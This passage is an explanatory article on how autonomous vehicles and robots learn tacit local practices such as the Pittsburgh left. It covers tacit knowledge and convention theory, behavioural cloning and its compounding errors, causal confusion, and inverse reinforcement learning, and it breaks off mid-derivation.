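# How Autonomous Vehicles and Robots Learn Unwritten Local Practice from People

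## Tacit knowledge and local convention

A local practice is an unwritten way that most experienced people in one place handle a recurring situation. For example, drivers in one city may let a waiting car turn ahead of them, and machinists in a particular shop may ease off when a cut starts to sound wrong. An autonomous vehicle or robot that hasn't learned the local practice can obey every written rule and still get stuck, or do something that nobody around it expects.

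Researchers on automated driving treat following local convention as part of driving well. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting the social expectations of other road users, which include local driving cultures and informal traffic rules. It also notes that little research has modelled how driving norms differ between cultures.

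Local practice is hard to teach to a machine because experienced people often cannot describe what they do. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit. Much of local practice also makes sense only because other people there expect it, which makes it a convention.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell", and the standard example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist coordinates a complicated pattern of muscle movements and so must in some sense know them, yet may have no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of what they are. Polanyi's explanation in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is that the rider attends to the ride as a whole and merely relies on the particulars. Attending to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat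 instead of the ball and misses the stroke.

Polanyi argued that instruction works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what the teacher leaves unsaid, so people can teach skills that they cannot fully state. A conventional computer program carries out only what the programmer wrote, and it lacks whatever the programmer could not put into words. Machine learning from examples is, in effect, an attempt to build a program that can fill in those gaps as a pupil does.

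The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi treated several kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorts them by what stops people from putting them into words.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or, as Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, they may not realize that a newcomer needs to be told. For example, couriers may never mention that a depot's north gate sticks, but an engineer can find out by asking the right question.

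*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi's formula says that a rider who is off balance by an angle α should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human can ride by that formula, but *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's remark that a robot with much faster reactions might. Engineers can therefore obtain some somatic knowledge through measurement and physics, even when the rider cannot describe it.

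*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. Collins's main example is language, since no single speaker decides what counts as correct English. He also gives the example of cycling. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it in traffic takes collective knowledge, because the unspoken conventions of traffic "vary hugely from place to place" (quoted by the economist Lynne Kiesling in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). Drivers face the same conventions, so the point also applies to cars.

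Most real skills mix different kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still pass depends on what the customers' society accepts. Expertise can also be common. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) counts ordinary driving as an expertise that nearly everyone in Western societies has, acquired by living among other drivers. People overlook such skills because everyone around them has them too.

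In the passage that Kiesling quotes, Collins treated the conventions of traffic as collective tacit knowledge and called them "unknowable to any entity but humans". The claim looks too strong. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objected that if people can detect the cues that show what is appropriate in a given context, then somebody could in principle codify those cues and program them. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputed the premise that a collective owns knowledge, because Collins's evidence shows only people interacting with one another. Collins had elsewhere made the weaker claim that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". More recently, Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, credited systems built on neural networks with the potential to keep up with changing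 human knowledge. The argument still matters in practice because traffic conventions change as the people who share them change. A machine therefore needs continuing contact with those people, since a rulebook compiled once will go out of date.

In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Those who copied a working model included a short electrical lead at the top, without necessarily knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this was not knowledge at all, since nobody knew the lead's length mattered and the scientists succeeded by copying. A robot trained to copy people can likewise pick up practices that work for reasons nobody understands, as well as faults that nobody has noticed.

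### Convention, and what resembles it

The philosopher David Lewis gave the word "convention" a narrower meaning in *Convention* (1969) than it has in everyday speech, where it can mean almost any custom. Roughly, a regular way of behaving in a recurring situation is a convention in a population when nearly everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone prefers to follow it if the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if people had settled on it instead. Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

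Several other things produce regular behaviour and look much the same from outside.

| Kind | What keeps it going | On the road | With a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Each person expects the others to follow it | Cars from two lanes alternate where the lanes merge | A delivery robot keeps to the side of the corridor that the staff use |
| Law | An authority can enforce it | Stopping at a red light | A factory robot stops when someone opens its safety gate, as regulations require |
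| Moral norm | A reason that holds whatever others do | Slowing down near playing children | A delivery robot leaves a ramp clear for a wheelchair user |
| Habit | One person's repetition | A driver always parks in the same row | An operator always starts a robot arm at the left-hand bin |
| Personal style | One person's taste or temperament | A driver brakes late and hard | An operator guides the arm in quick, wide sweeps |

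One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if everybody else stopped doing the same thing. There would be no reason left to follow a convention, and following it might become dangerous. A driver would still have reason to slow down near children, and the driver with the favourite parking row would not notice any difference.

These kinds of practice overlap. Driving on the right, for example, is a convention that the law also enforces. Other local practices may not be conventions. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* reports that rush-hour drivers near Ann Arbor, Michigan, regularly cross a double yellow line to queue for a left turn onto a freeway. This is only doubtfully a convention, because a driver might well gain by doing it whatever the others did.

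A recording used to train a machine may show a car slowing down, but it doesn't show whether the driver slowed out of courtesy, fear of a fine or temperament. The machine's designers have to work that out. A system that copies one taxi driver may learn that driver's habit of braking late along with the city's customs.

### The Pittsburgh left

In south-western Pennsylvania, when a traffic light turns green, courteous drivers going straight let one oncoming car turn left in front of them before they set off. Traffic law there, as elsewhere in the United States, requires the turning driver to yield. The practice is known as the "Pittsburgh left", and Claims Journal reports that Boston drivers do it too.

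A small table of invented payoffs shows why it works and why it is risky. Higher numbers are better, and the turner's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Oncoming driver waits | Oncoming driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Turner goes** | 3, 2 | −100, −100 |
| **Turner waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Two of the four outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing course alone. In one, the turner goes and the oncoming driver waits. If the turner waited instead, neither would move and the turner's payoff would drop from 3 to 0; if the oncoming driver went instead, they would crash. In the other, the oncoming driver goes and the turner waits, which is an equilibrium for similar reasons. The law prescribes the second outcome, while local practice follows the first. Either could serve as a convention in Lewis's sense, but if one driver follows the law and the other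 follows the custom, they will either crash or both wait.

How sure must the turner be? Let p be the probability that the oncoming driver yields. Then:

- going is worth 3p − 100(1 − p), which is 103p − 100;
- waiting is worth 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 − p.

Going is the better choice only if 104p > 101, which means p must exceed 101/104, or about 97%. A more realistic loss for a crash raises this threshold. If the loss is L instead of 100, the threshold is (L + 1)/(L + 4), which is about 99.7% when L is 1,000.

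This is a demanding standard, and knowing the custom will rarely be enough to meet it. If 80% of drivers in a city yielded on a fresh green, the practice would be well established, but a turning driver who relied on it alone would still be taking too great a risk. To get from 80% to about 97%, the turning driver needs a sign from the particular driver opposite, perhaps a nod, or a car that has not moved a moment after the green. That sign must be at least 8.4 times as likely to come from a driver who is going to yield as from one who is about to go. Experienced drivers read such signs without being able to list them, so safety depends a good deal on the tacit part of the skill.

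The oncoming driver, by contrast, needs only a slight suspicion that the other car will turn for waiting to be the better choice. If q is the probability that the turner goes, waiting is worth 2q and going is worth 3 − 103q, so waiting is better once q exceeds 1/35, or about 3%. That may explain an early engineering solution, described in Claims Journal, in which Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh taught its automated cars to handle the practice by waiting a full second or longer at a green light for the intersection to clear. The rule covers only the oncoming driver's half of the practice, where a mistake wastes about a second. Turning first still requires the 97% confidence, because a mistake there causes a collision.

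The table treats the two decisions as simultaneous, whereas real drivers creep forward, watch each other and brake. It also omits the pedestrians who may be stepping onto the crossing that the turning car is about to enter.

### Automated cars without local knowledge

Early field reports show what happened when cars went onto public roads without this sort of knowledge. ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?*, citing the New York Times, describes a 2009 test in which a Google self-driving car got stuck at a four-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop and then proceed in order of arrival. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they never quite did. Google planned to have the car inch forward and look for an opening. Human drivers also do this, which shows others that they mean to go.

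The written rule for a four-way stop is incomplete. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016) ask what counts as arriving when cars stop, or keep rolling, at different distances from their lines. Nissan had hired the two social scientists to study how people use the road, because driving customs differ from place to place. The director of its research centre told Auto Express, in *Nissan driverless car tech will adapt to local driving habits*, that what is acceptable in São Paulo is not acceptable in Silicon Valley. The team filmed intersections with fixed cameras and interviewed people on the spot. They also travelled with drivers and walkers and reviewed the recordings with them afterwards.

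Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin found a practice they named "piggybacking". Suppose a blue car reaches the stop before a yellow one, so it should go first. A red car is already crossing and blocks the blue car's way but not the yellow car's. The yellow car goes through alongside the red one, ahead of its turn, and nobody minds. Nissan's engineers took to this idea readily. The researchers thought this was because the software already had a concept of queuing order and could tell whether a path was clear, so the practice fitted its existing logic.

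Other observations did not fit any category. In one scene, two women step off the kerb as if to cross, then stop, look around and point. The waiting driver sees at once that they are working out where to go, and drives on. To draw the same conclusion, a car would have to recognise that the women are together. In another scene, a woman takes a large step into the road behind a parked car. Software that tracks moving objects may register a hazard, but a person would see that she is walking round to the driver's door. The engineers had asked for diagrams of the states a road user can be in, such as "waiting" and "crossing", and the transitions between them. The social scientists found these diagrams extremely hard to draw and thought they left out something essential.

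A machine that learns from examples does not need those diagrams, because nobody has to spell out the practice in advance. But it still has to perceive what people do. If its sensors miss a nod, or its software discards it, no number of examples will teach the machine what the nod means.

Acting on such signals is even harder. *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle*, a field study with video recordings, describes drivers negotiating through their windscreens with gestures, head nods and even lip-reading. The Nissan team had hoped to give a car a strip of lights that would take part in such exchanges. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* reports that real negotiation required continuous perception and adjustment far beyond what the system could then do, so the team settled for a strip that displays what the car is about to do. Nissan showed it on a concept car in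 Tokyo in October 2015.

Vinkhuyzen later worked with Barry Brown and Mathias Broth on *The Halting Problem* (2023), which closely analyses 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). In The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, Brown describes the cars' tendency to stop in the middle of the road as soon as the software meets something it treats as a problem. Brown (2024) writes in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users communicate through how they move, making and accepting offers, showing urgency and making requests. Where people take a slowing car as an offer to let them go first, a car that slows for some internal reason will mislead them.

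YouTube clips can show that a kind of failure exists but not how often it happens, because people chose which clips to upload. The cars in them also predate today's. However, in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown maintains that computers still struggle to understand the social side of traffic.

### How people can teach a machine

What follows uses a few terms from machine learning. An *observation* is what a machine's cameras and other sensors pick up at a given moment, which is always less than what is there. An *action* is what the machine then does, such as braking or closing a gripper. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action from the observation. It is usually a neural network, a large formula containing many numbers that are adjusted during training. A *trajectory* is a recorded or planned sequence of situations and actions, such as those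 between the light turning green and the car clearing the junction.

A *reward function* is a formula that scores behaviour, and the machine tries to make the score as high as possible. The turner's payoffs in the table above are a very small example. A usable version would have to weigh gaps, speeds, delays and passenger comfort, but the drivers who balance these every day cannot write down the weights, because their knowledge is tacit. They can still teach the machine in three main ways.

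An experienced operator, such as a Pittsburgh taxi driver, shows the car how to do the task by doing it while the car records, without explaining anything. Each time a light turns green, the recording provides a *demonstration*, a trajectory that serves as training data.

**Comparing.** The same driver watches two clips of a car at the junction and picks the better one. Polanyi observed that people can recognise a familiar face without being able to say which features they recognise it by. Comparison relies on the same ability, because the driver only has to recognise good driving when they see it. Fitting a reward function or a policy to such choices is called *preference learning*.

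A person can teach a machine by **correcting** it as it drives, taking over when it goes wrong. For instance, the person might brake when the machine starts to turn in front of someone who isn't going to yield. These *interventions* provide information about situations caused by the machine's own mistakes. Recordings of a good taxi driver may contain hardly any such situations, because a good driver seldom gets into them.

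## Learning by copying experienced operators

The most direct way to use demonstrations is to train a policy to do what the demonstrator did. Researchers call this *behavioural cloning*.

### From recording to driving

Suppose engineers want a car to learn what Pittsburgh taxi drivers do when a light turns green. They fit a taxi with the same sensors as the automated car and log the driver's steering, accelerator and brake, perhaps ten times a second. Software then splits the log into pairs, each an observation and the driver's action at that moment. At that rate, an hour of driving gives 36,000 pairs. Each observation may need to include the last second or so of sensor data, because a single image doesn't show whether a car is stationary or creeping forward.

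Training adjusts the numbers inside the policy until its outputs match the driver's actions as closely as possible. A *loss* measures the mismatch. When the action is a choice, such as "go" or "wait", the usual loss for one pair is −log π(a | o), where π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave to the driver's action a after observation o. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, engineers often use the squared difference between the policy's angle and the driver's.

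In deployment, the car feeds its sensor readings to the policy, carries out the resulting action, and repeats this a tenth of a second later. During training, every observation came from the taxi driver's driving, but now each one depends on what the policy did a moment earlier. The training loss doesn't account for this dependence.

### Early clones of drivers, pilots and crane operators

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The network learned from simulated road images, which took hours to generate and did not always resemble real roads. A network trained on gentle curves performed poorly on a sharp one.

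Pomerleau therefore switched to having the network copy a human driver, as *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 output units, each representing a steering direction. While a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, the software trained the network on the current image and the driver's current steering. After about five minutes, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on.

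This worked only because Pomerleau dealt with a flaw in the demonstrations. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back there. The software shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 cm, and calculated the steering that would correct each shift. The network learned from these images to recover from errors the driver hadn't made.

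Around the same time, other researchers were teaching computers to copy skilled machine operators. Šuc (1999) traces this work back to a 1969 study by Chambers and Donald Michie. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues used logs of people flying a simulated aircraft to derive a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the instrument readings that ends in an action. They then used the tree as an autopilot that had to follow a set flight plan. Bratko (1997) lists similar studies of pole balancing, container cranes and electrical discharge machining, which uses sparks to shape metal parts.

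In *Using Machine Learning to Understand Operator's Skill*, Bratko and Šuc write about tacit control skills, which operators can demonstrate but often cannot completely describe. A crane operator, for example, must move a load quickly but have it arrive without swinging. Bratko and Šuc wanted a clone of the operator's skill to help explain it as well as perform it. Urbančič (2001) reports two series of experiments on how people learn to control cranes, one with a simulator and one with a physical model of a container crane.

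Bratko reports successful clones in every domain, and some of them outperformed the person they copied. This "clean-up effect" probably occurs because the operator's slips vary from one run to the next while the underlying skill stays the same, so fitting many examples removes much of the noise. But the clones lacked robustness. Šuc blamed their structure, which captured neither cause and effect nor the operator's goals. Šuc and Bratko later tried to recover the subgoals that operators pursue unconsciously.

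### How small errors grow

Each mistake by a cloned policy changes what it observes next. If a car drifts 20 cm towards the kerb, its cameras show the road from an angle that may not appear in the recordings. The next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the drift gets worse. This is called *compounding error*.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case for behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the policy has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can spoil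 up to T steps.

A policy that matches the expert 99.9% of the time on recordings has an error rate of ε = 0.001. At ten decisions a second, it makes T = 600 decisions in a minute, so it could go wrong on up to T²ε = 360 of them, more than half. If every slip ruined all the steps after it, the policy would have about a 45% chance of slipping at least once in the minute and would average about 149 bad steps.

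Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy.
2. Let the policy act, and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these answers to the training data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

The expert now labels the situations the learner itself gets into. The limit on the extra cost becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is about 1, the limit in the example falls from 360 steps to 0.6.

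That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage because it uses the same ε in both cases, although the learner's own situations are more varied and may be harder to fit. The advantage also depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. When nobody could recover, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. A driver can usually recover from drifting within a lane, but may not be able to recover from turning left in front of a car that isn't going to yield.

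In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that a cloned policy did not improve as they added more laps by a human expert, because the laps were all very similar. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration showed how to get away from one.

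The method is awkward on a real road because the learner has to make its mistakes in traffic, and the expert has to judge what they would have done without feeling the car respond. In a more practical version, covered in a later section, a supervising driver takes over when the car goes wrong.

### What newer theory changes

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with the logarithmic loss described above, cloning error can grow only in proportion to T, rather than T². This result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one policy serves for every step, and that the chosen type of policy can represent the expert. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for extra labels cannot improve on this.

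If the expert's actions vary at random, the learner's error can again grow with T². This matters for local practice because a data set pooled from many drivers looks to the learner like one driver who yields at random.

The result also depends on matching the expert's action exactly, which is possible for "go" or "wait" but not for a steering angle, which will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that without an exact match, a clone's errors in use can be exponentially larger, as T grows, than its errors on the recordings. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves and the actions of both expert and clone change smoothly and predictably.

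Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around this. The policy can output a short sequence of actions, or *action chunk*, and complete it before using new observations. Plain cloning also works well when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording can supply the missing examples of recovery, without repeatedly questioning the expert. Pomerleau's shifted images had a similar purpose. Steering disturbances are easy to add in a simulator, but few taxi drivers would accept them while carrying passengers.

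It is still unclear why action chunks work so well. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, introduced small action errors in twelve simulated and benchmark manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank. Errors could confidently be said to shrink in only a few situations, whether the robot continued its chunk or replanned. Compounding error is probably only part of the explanation.

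### When half the drivers go left and half go right

Suppose a van has stopped in the road, and there is room to pass on either side. Half of the recorded drivers steer left, which counts as −1, and half steer right, which counts as +1. A policy trained with squared error looks for the steering value s that makes the average loss smallest:

½(s + 1)² + ½(s − 1)² = s² + 1.

Squared error is smallest at s = 0, which means driving straight into the van. Nobody demonstrated this action, and more data would not change the result. *RoCUS* (2020) cites this problem as the reason for not using squared error in a robot navigation task.

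Averaging produced the clean-up effect in the early clones. It helps when operators' actions vary randomly around one good action, but it fails when there are two good actions with a bad one between them. At the Pittsburgh junction, if half the oncoming drivers wait when the light turns green and half set off normally, the average is to set off at half speed, which the turning driver could easily take for an offer to yield.

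A policy can avoid this problem by outputting a probability for each of several actions, so that "left" and "right" can both be likely while "straight on" has a probability near zero. The simplest version divides the steering range into bins. Another uses a hidden variable to select one way of doing the task before the network computes the detailed actions. Many recent robots use a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and repeatedly removes noise until an action remains. In principle, some starting numbers lead to "left" and others to "right".

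*Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) found that, in simulated driving, a policy trained to copy demonstrations with a squared-error loss could not represent conflicting decisions at the same junction, while a diffusion policy could turn either way. The diffusion policy was less consistent on longer routes with many junctions. Adding a squared-error term during training only made its driving more reliable, and it could still turn either way.

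A policy can also learn nearly every valid option and still fail often. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four navigation tasks, each with several valid routes. The averaging policy failed every attempt on all four. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the more flexible policies found nearly all of the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts, partly because some of their paths fell between valid routes.

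Flexible policies may also drop one of the options. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to rotate a T-shaped block that could turn equally well clockwise or anticlockwise. They balanced the data by pairing every demonstration with its mirror image. Each policy still pushed the block in one direction in 97.6% of trials on average, and that direction differed between training runs. Matching the random starting numbers to similar actions during training recovered much of the lost variety. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in a grasping task and attributes it to the way people build training data sets.

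A policy that always passes a van on the left, even though human drivers pass on both sides, at least avoids hitting it. But losing the variety in human driving can matter for local practice. If a city's drivers are evenly split between yielding and not yielding, a car trained to copy them might always yield or never yield, depending on the random numbers used in training.

Keeping both options can also be a mistake. Datres and colleagues note that demonstrations can vary because of something missing from the observations. Perhaps the drivers who turned first at the Pittsburgh junction had all seen a nod, and those who waited had not. If the car's cameras miss the nod, the recordings will look like an even split. A policy that reproduces the split will then turn first at random half of the time, even though the drivers' choices weren't random. Before training a policy to preserve two customs,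 engineers should check whether the drivers were following one custom that depends on a cue the sensors miss.

### Cues that accompany the action

A policy can also predict the driver's actions correctly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera can see the dashboard, the light predicts braking very well, and a policy can achieve a low training loss by braking only when the light is on. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The policy drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information.

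*Causal confusion* occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the operator's action but does not cause it. Relying on any cue that predicts the action well lowers the training loss, whether or not the cue causes the action.

The driver's own recent behaviour is a common false cue for a model trained to copy it. A 30-second wait at a red light, recorded ten times a second, gives 300 pairs of observation and action. In 299 of them a stationary car stays where it is, and in one it sets off. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right 99.7% of the time, but a car that follows it will never leave the junction. Researchers call this the inertia problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the more general case, in which a policy that can see past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

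De Haan and colleagues cite results from a realistic driving game that compared two policies, only one of which saw the car's recent path. That policy was better at predicting held-out human driving, but when the two drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4. Removing the history would also remove signs of local practice such as creeping forward and hesitating, which are visible only over time. Misleading prediction scores like these are one reason to let a policy drive in tests instead of only comparing its outputs with recordings, as a later section explains.

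Several methods offer a partial remedy. De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking the expert about situations where versions of the policy disagreed. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where the demonstrator looked to direct training towards the relevant parts of the image. Gaze data is promising for tacit skills because drivers may look in the right place even if they couldn't say what mattered there. It won't capture everything, since people also use sound and peripheral vision.

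*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard. It finds that each known case has needed its own fix, unless developers are willing to ask an expert repeatedly.

### Recording the skill of hands

A driver acts through a steering wheel and pedals, whose movements are easy to log. A machinist or polisher uses the whole hand and arm, and much of the skill lies in how hard they press. Engineers can record this in several ways.

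| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hand guiding | The operator holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task | The arm's weight and friction change how the operator moves |
| Teleoperation | The operator controls the robot from a distance, for example by moving a second arm | The operator may feel little or nothing of the contact |
| Instrumented tools | The operator works normally with a tool that records motion and force | The robot's hand and reach differ from the operator's |
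| Muscle sensing | Electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical activity of muscles | Signals are noisy and vary with the person and electrode position |

Force is worth recording as well as position, because position can be a poor guide to it. Suppose a worker polishing a panel presses on it with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. A robot arm that resists displacement with 20 newtons per millimetre can reproduce this by aiming half a millimetre below the surface. If the next panel is half a millimetre thicker, the same path doubles the force to 20 newtons. If it is half a millimetre thinner, the tool barely touches it. The worker would adjust to either panel without noticing. A policy can learn to do so only if the recordings include force and the robot can sense it.

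Fitting a peg into a tight hole poses a related problem. The operator slides the peg about until they feel the edge, then changes its angle. A recording of position alone shows only a wobble, and a clone may reproduce the wobble without responding to the edge. Muscle sensing shows when the operator stiffens their arm, which recordings of position and force miss. People can do this by tensing opposing muscles, without moving or pressing harder, and it is useful just before a contact that might knock the tool aside.

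Datres and colleagues tested cloning on the delicate skill of grasping tissue with a surgical robot. They designed the task so that the demonstrations contained two distinct ways of doing it. A policy that predicted a single average action succeeded in 0% of attempts. A policy that could represent both ways, but settled on one during training, succeeded in 85%. For this task, performing one method well mattered more than reproducing the full variety of the demonstrations.

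The same study suggests why developers may not notice the problem from laboratory results. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct continuations each data set contained for a typical situation. Looking 30 actions ahead, they found about 2.3 for the tissue task but only 1.0 to 1.2 for five widely used simulated benchmarks, where the simple averaging policy remained competitive. A good score on those benchmarks therefore does not show that a method could handle a workshop in which two machinists do the same job differently.

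### Choosing the demonstrators

Someone demonstrating local practice needs experience with both the place and the task. An excellent driver who has just moved to Pittsburgh won't demonstrate the Pittsburgh left.

The number of people recorded also matters, often more than the number of hours. Suppose that 80% of a city's drivers always yield on a fresh green and 20% never do. A project that records one driver, chosen at random, has a 20% chance of learning the minority's habit, however many junctions that driver passes. With five drivers, the chance that most of them never yield falls to about 6%. Recording several people also helps separate custom from personal style, because a habit such as late braking is probably not a custom if it appears in only one person's data.

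Choosing drivers at random may be difficult. Taxi drivers are easy to recruit and know the city well, but they are paid by the trip and may skip precautions that other residents take. They may also drive more carefully when they know a camera is running. If volunteers drive differently from other residents, recording more volunteers won't correct the error.

Experts rarely need to recover from mistakes, so engineers can ask them to start from awkward positions, such as a car slightly out of its lane or a peg already jammed in its hole. Recordings of less skilled people contain more recoveries but also more mistakes. Engineers could train the policy on the recoveries and leave out the actions that led to them.

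Demonstrators should also rely only on information that the machine can get. Teleoperation through the robot's own cameras helps because the operator cannot respond to something the cameras miss. A machinist standing beside the machine may instead adjust its speed by listening to the cut. Unless the robot has a microphone, the recordings will show these changes without the sound that prompted them.

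### What demonstrations cannot show

A recording of a driver leaves out the driver's reasons, so a vehicle trained to copy it can make mistakes when conditions change. Suppose a driver always slows at a certain corner because of potholes. Once the city resurfaces the road, the driver will stop slowing there, but the vehicle may continue to.

Rare events are often missing from recordings. An event that happens on average once in 10,000 hours of driving has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 recorded hours. Even if it appears, one example among 36 million observations has almost no effect on the average loss. Engineers can give such examples more weight, but only if they already know which ones matter.

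Recordings also omit the actions that experienced people avoid. If local drivers never turn first at a junction just below the brow of a hill, the data contain no collisions there and nothing that marks the turn as dangerous. Training makes the vehicle less likely to turn in situations where the drivers waited, but gives no such guidance for situations they took care never to enter.

The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues relies on a similar gap. It describes two possible systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using its demonstrations. Copying one system's expert would make the other system unstable. To find out which system it is in, the learner would need to know what happens after actions the expert did not take.

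## Learning the reasons behind operators' choices

A car that has learned how much drivers dislike potholes, and not just where they slow down, will speed up once the city repairs the road. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to give machines this more useful knowledge by inferring a reward function that would explain what people did.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google, traces the reverse idea, inferring the reward function from behaviour, to work by Rudolf Kálmán in 1964.

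A machine that has a reward function can plan for situations that nobody demonstrated. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that known rewards make it possible to predict behaviour in a different environment. In an unfamiliar suburb, a machine can't use a taxi driver's preference for particular streets, but it can use the driver's dislike of narrow roads and awkward turns.

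A learned reward only works in a new place if it includes whatever mattered to the people demonstrating, and if people in the new place care about the same things. The machine must also predict the results of its actions. A map is enough for choosing a route, but at a junction the machine needs a model of the other drivers, whose expectations vary from city to city.

### The maximum-entropy form

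Much of the work on routes and pedestrians uses a method from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Let f(τ) be a list of features of a trajectory τ, such as its duration in minutes and its number of left turns, and let w be a list of weights, one per feature. The reward is the weighted sum w·f(τ). A feature that drivers avoid has a negative weight.

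The method looks for a probability P(τ) for every possible trajectory, such that the average features under P equal the average features f̃ of the demonstrations:

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. For the same trips, the model's expected totals should match the driver's. But many models would meet this condition, including one in which the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles until the totals match.

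To exclude such oddities, Ziebart and colleagues choose the P with the highest *entropy*, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. This P favours some trajectories over others only as far as matching the features requires. To find it, attach a multiplier to each constraint and maximise

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) − μ(Σ P(τ) − 1),

where the last term makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

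−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) − μ = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all trajectories. The reward weights are thus the multipliers on the feature constraints. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

It remains to find w. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is w·f̃ − log Z, and its slope with respect to w is f̃ minus the model's own average features. This gives the update

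w ← w + η(f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)),

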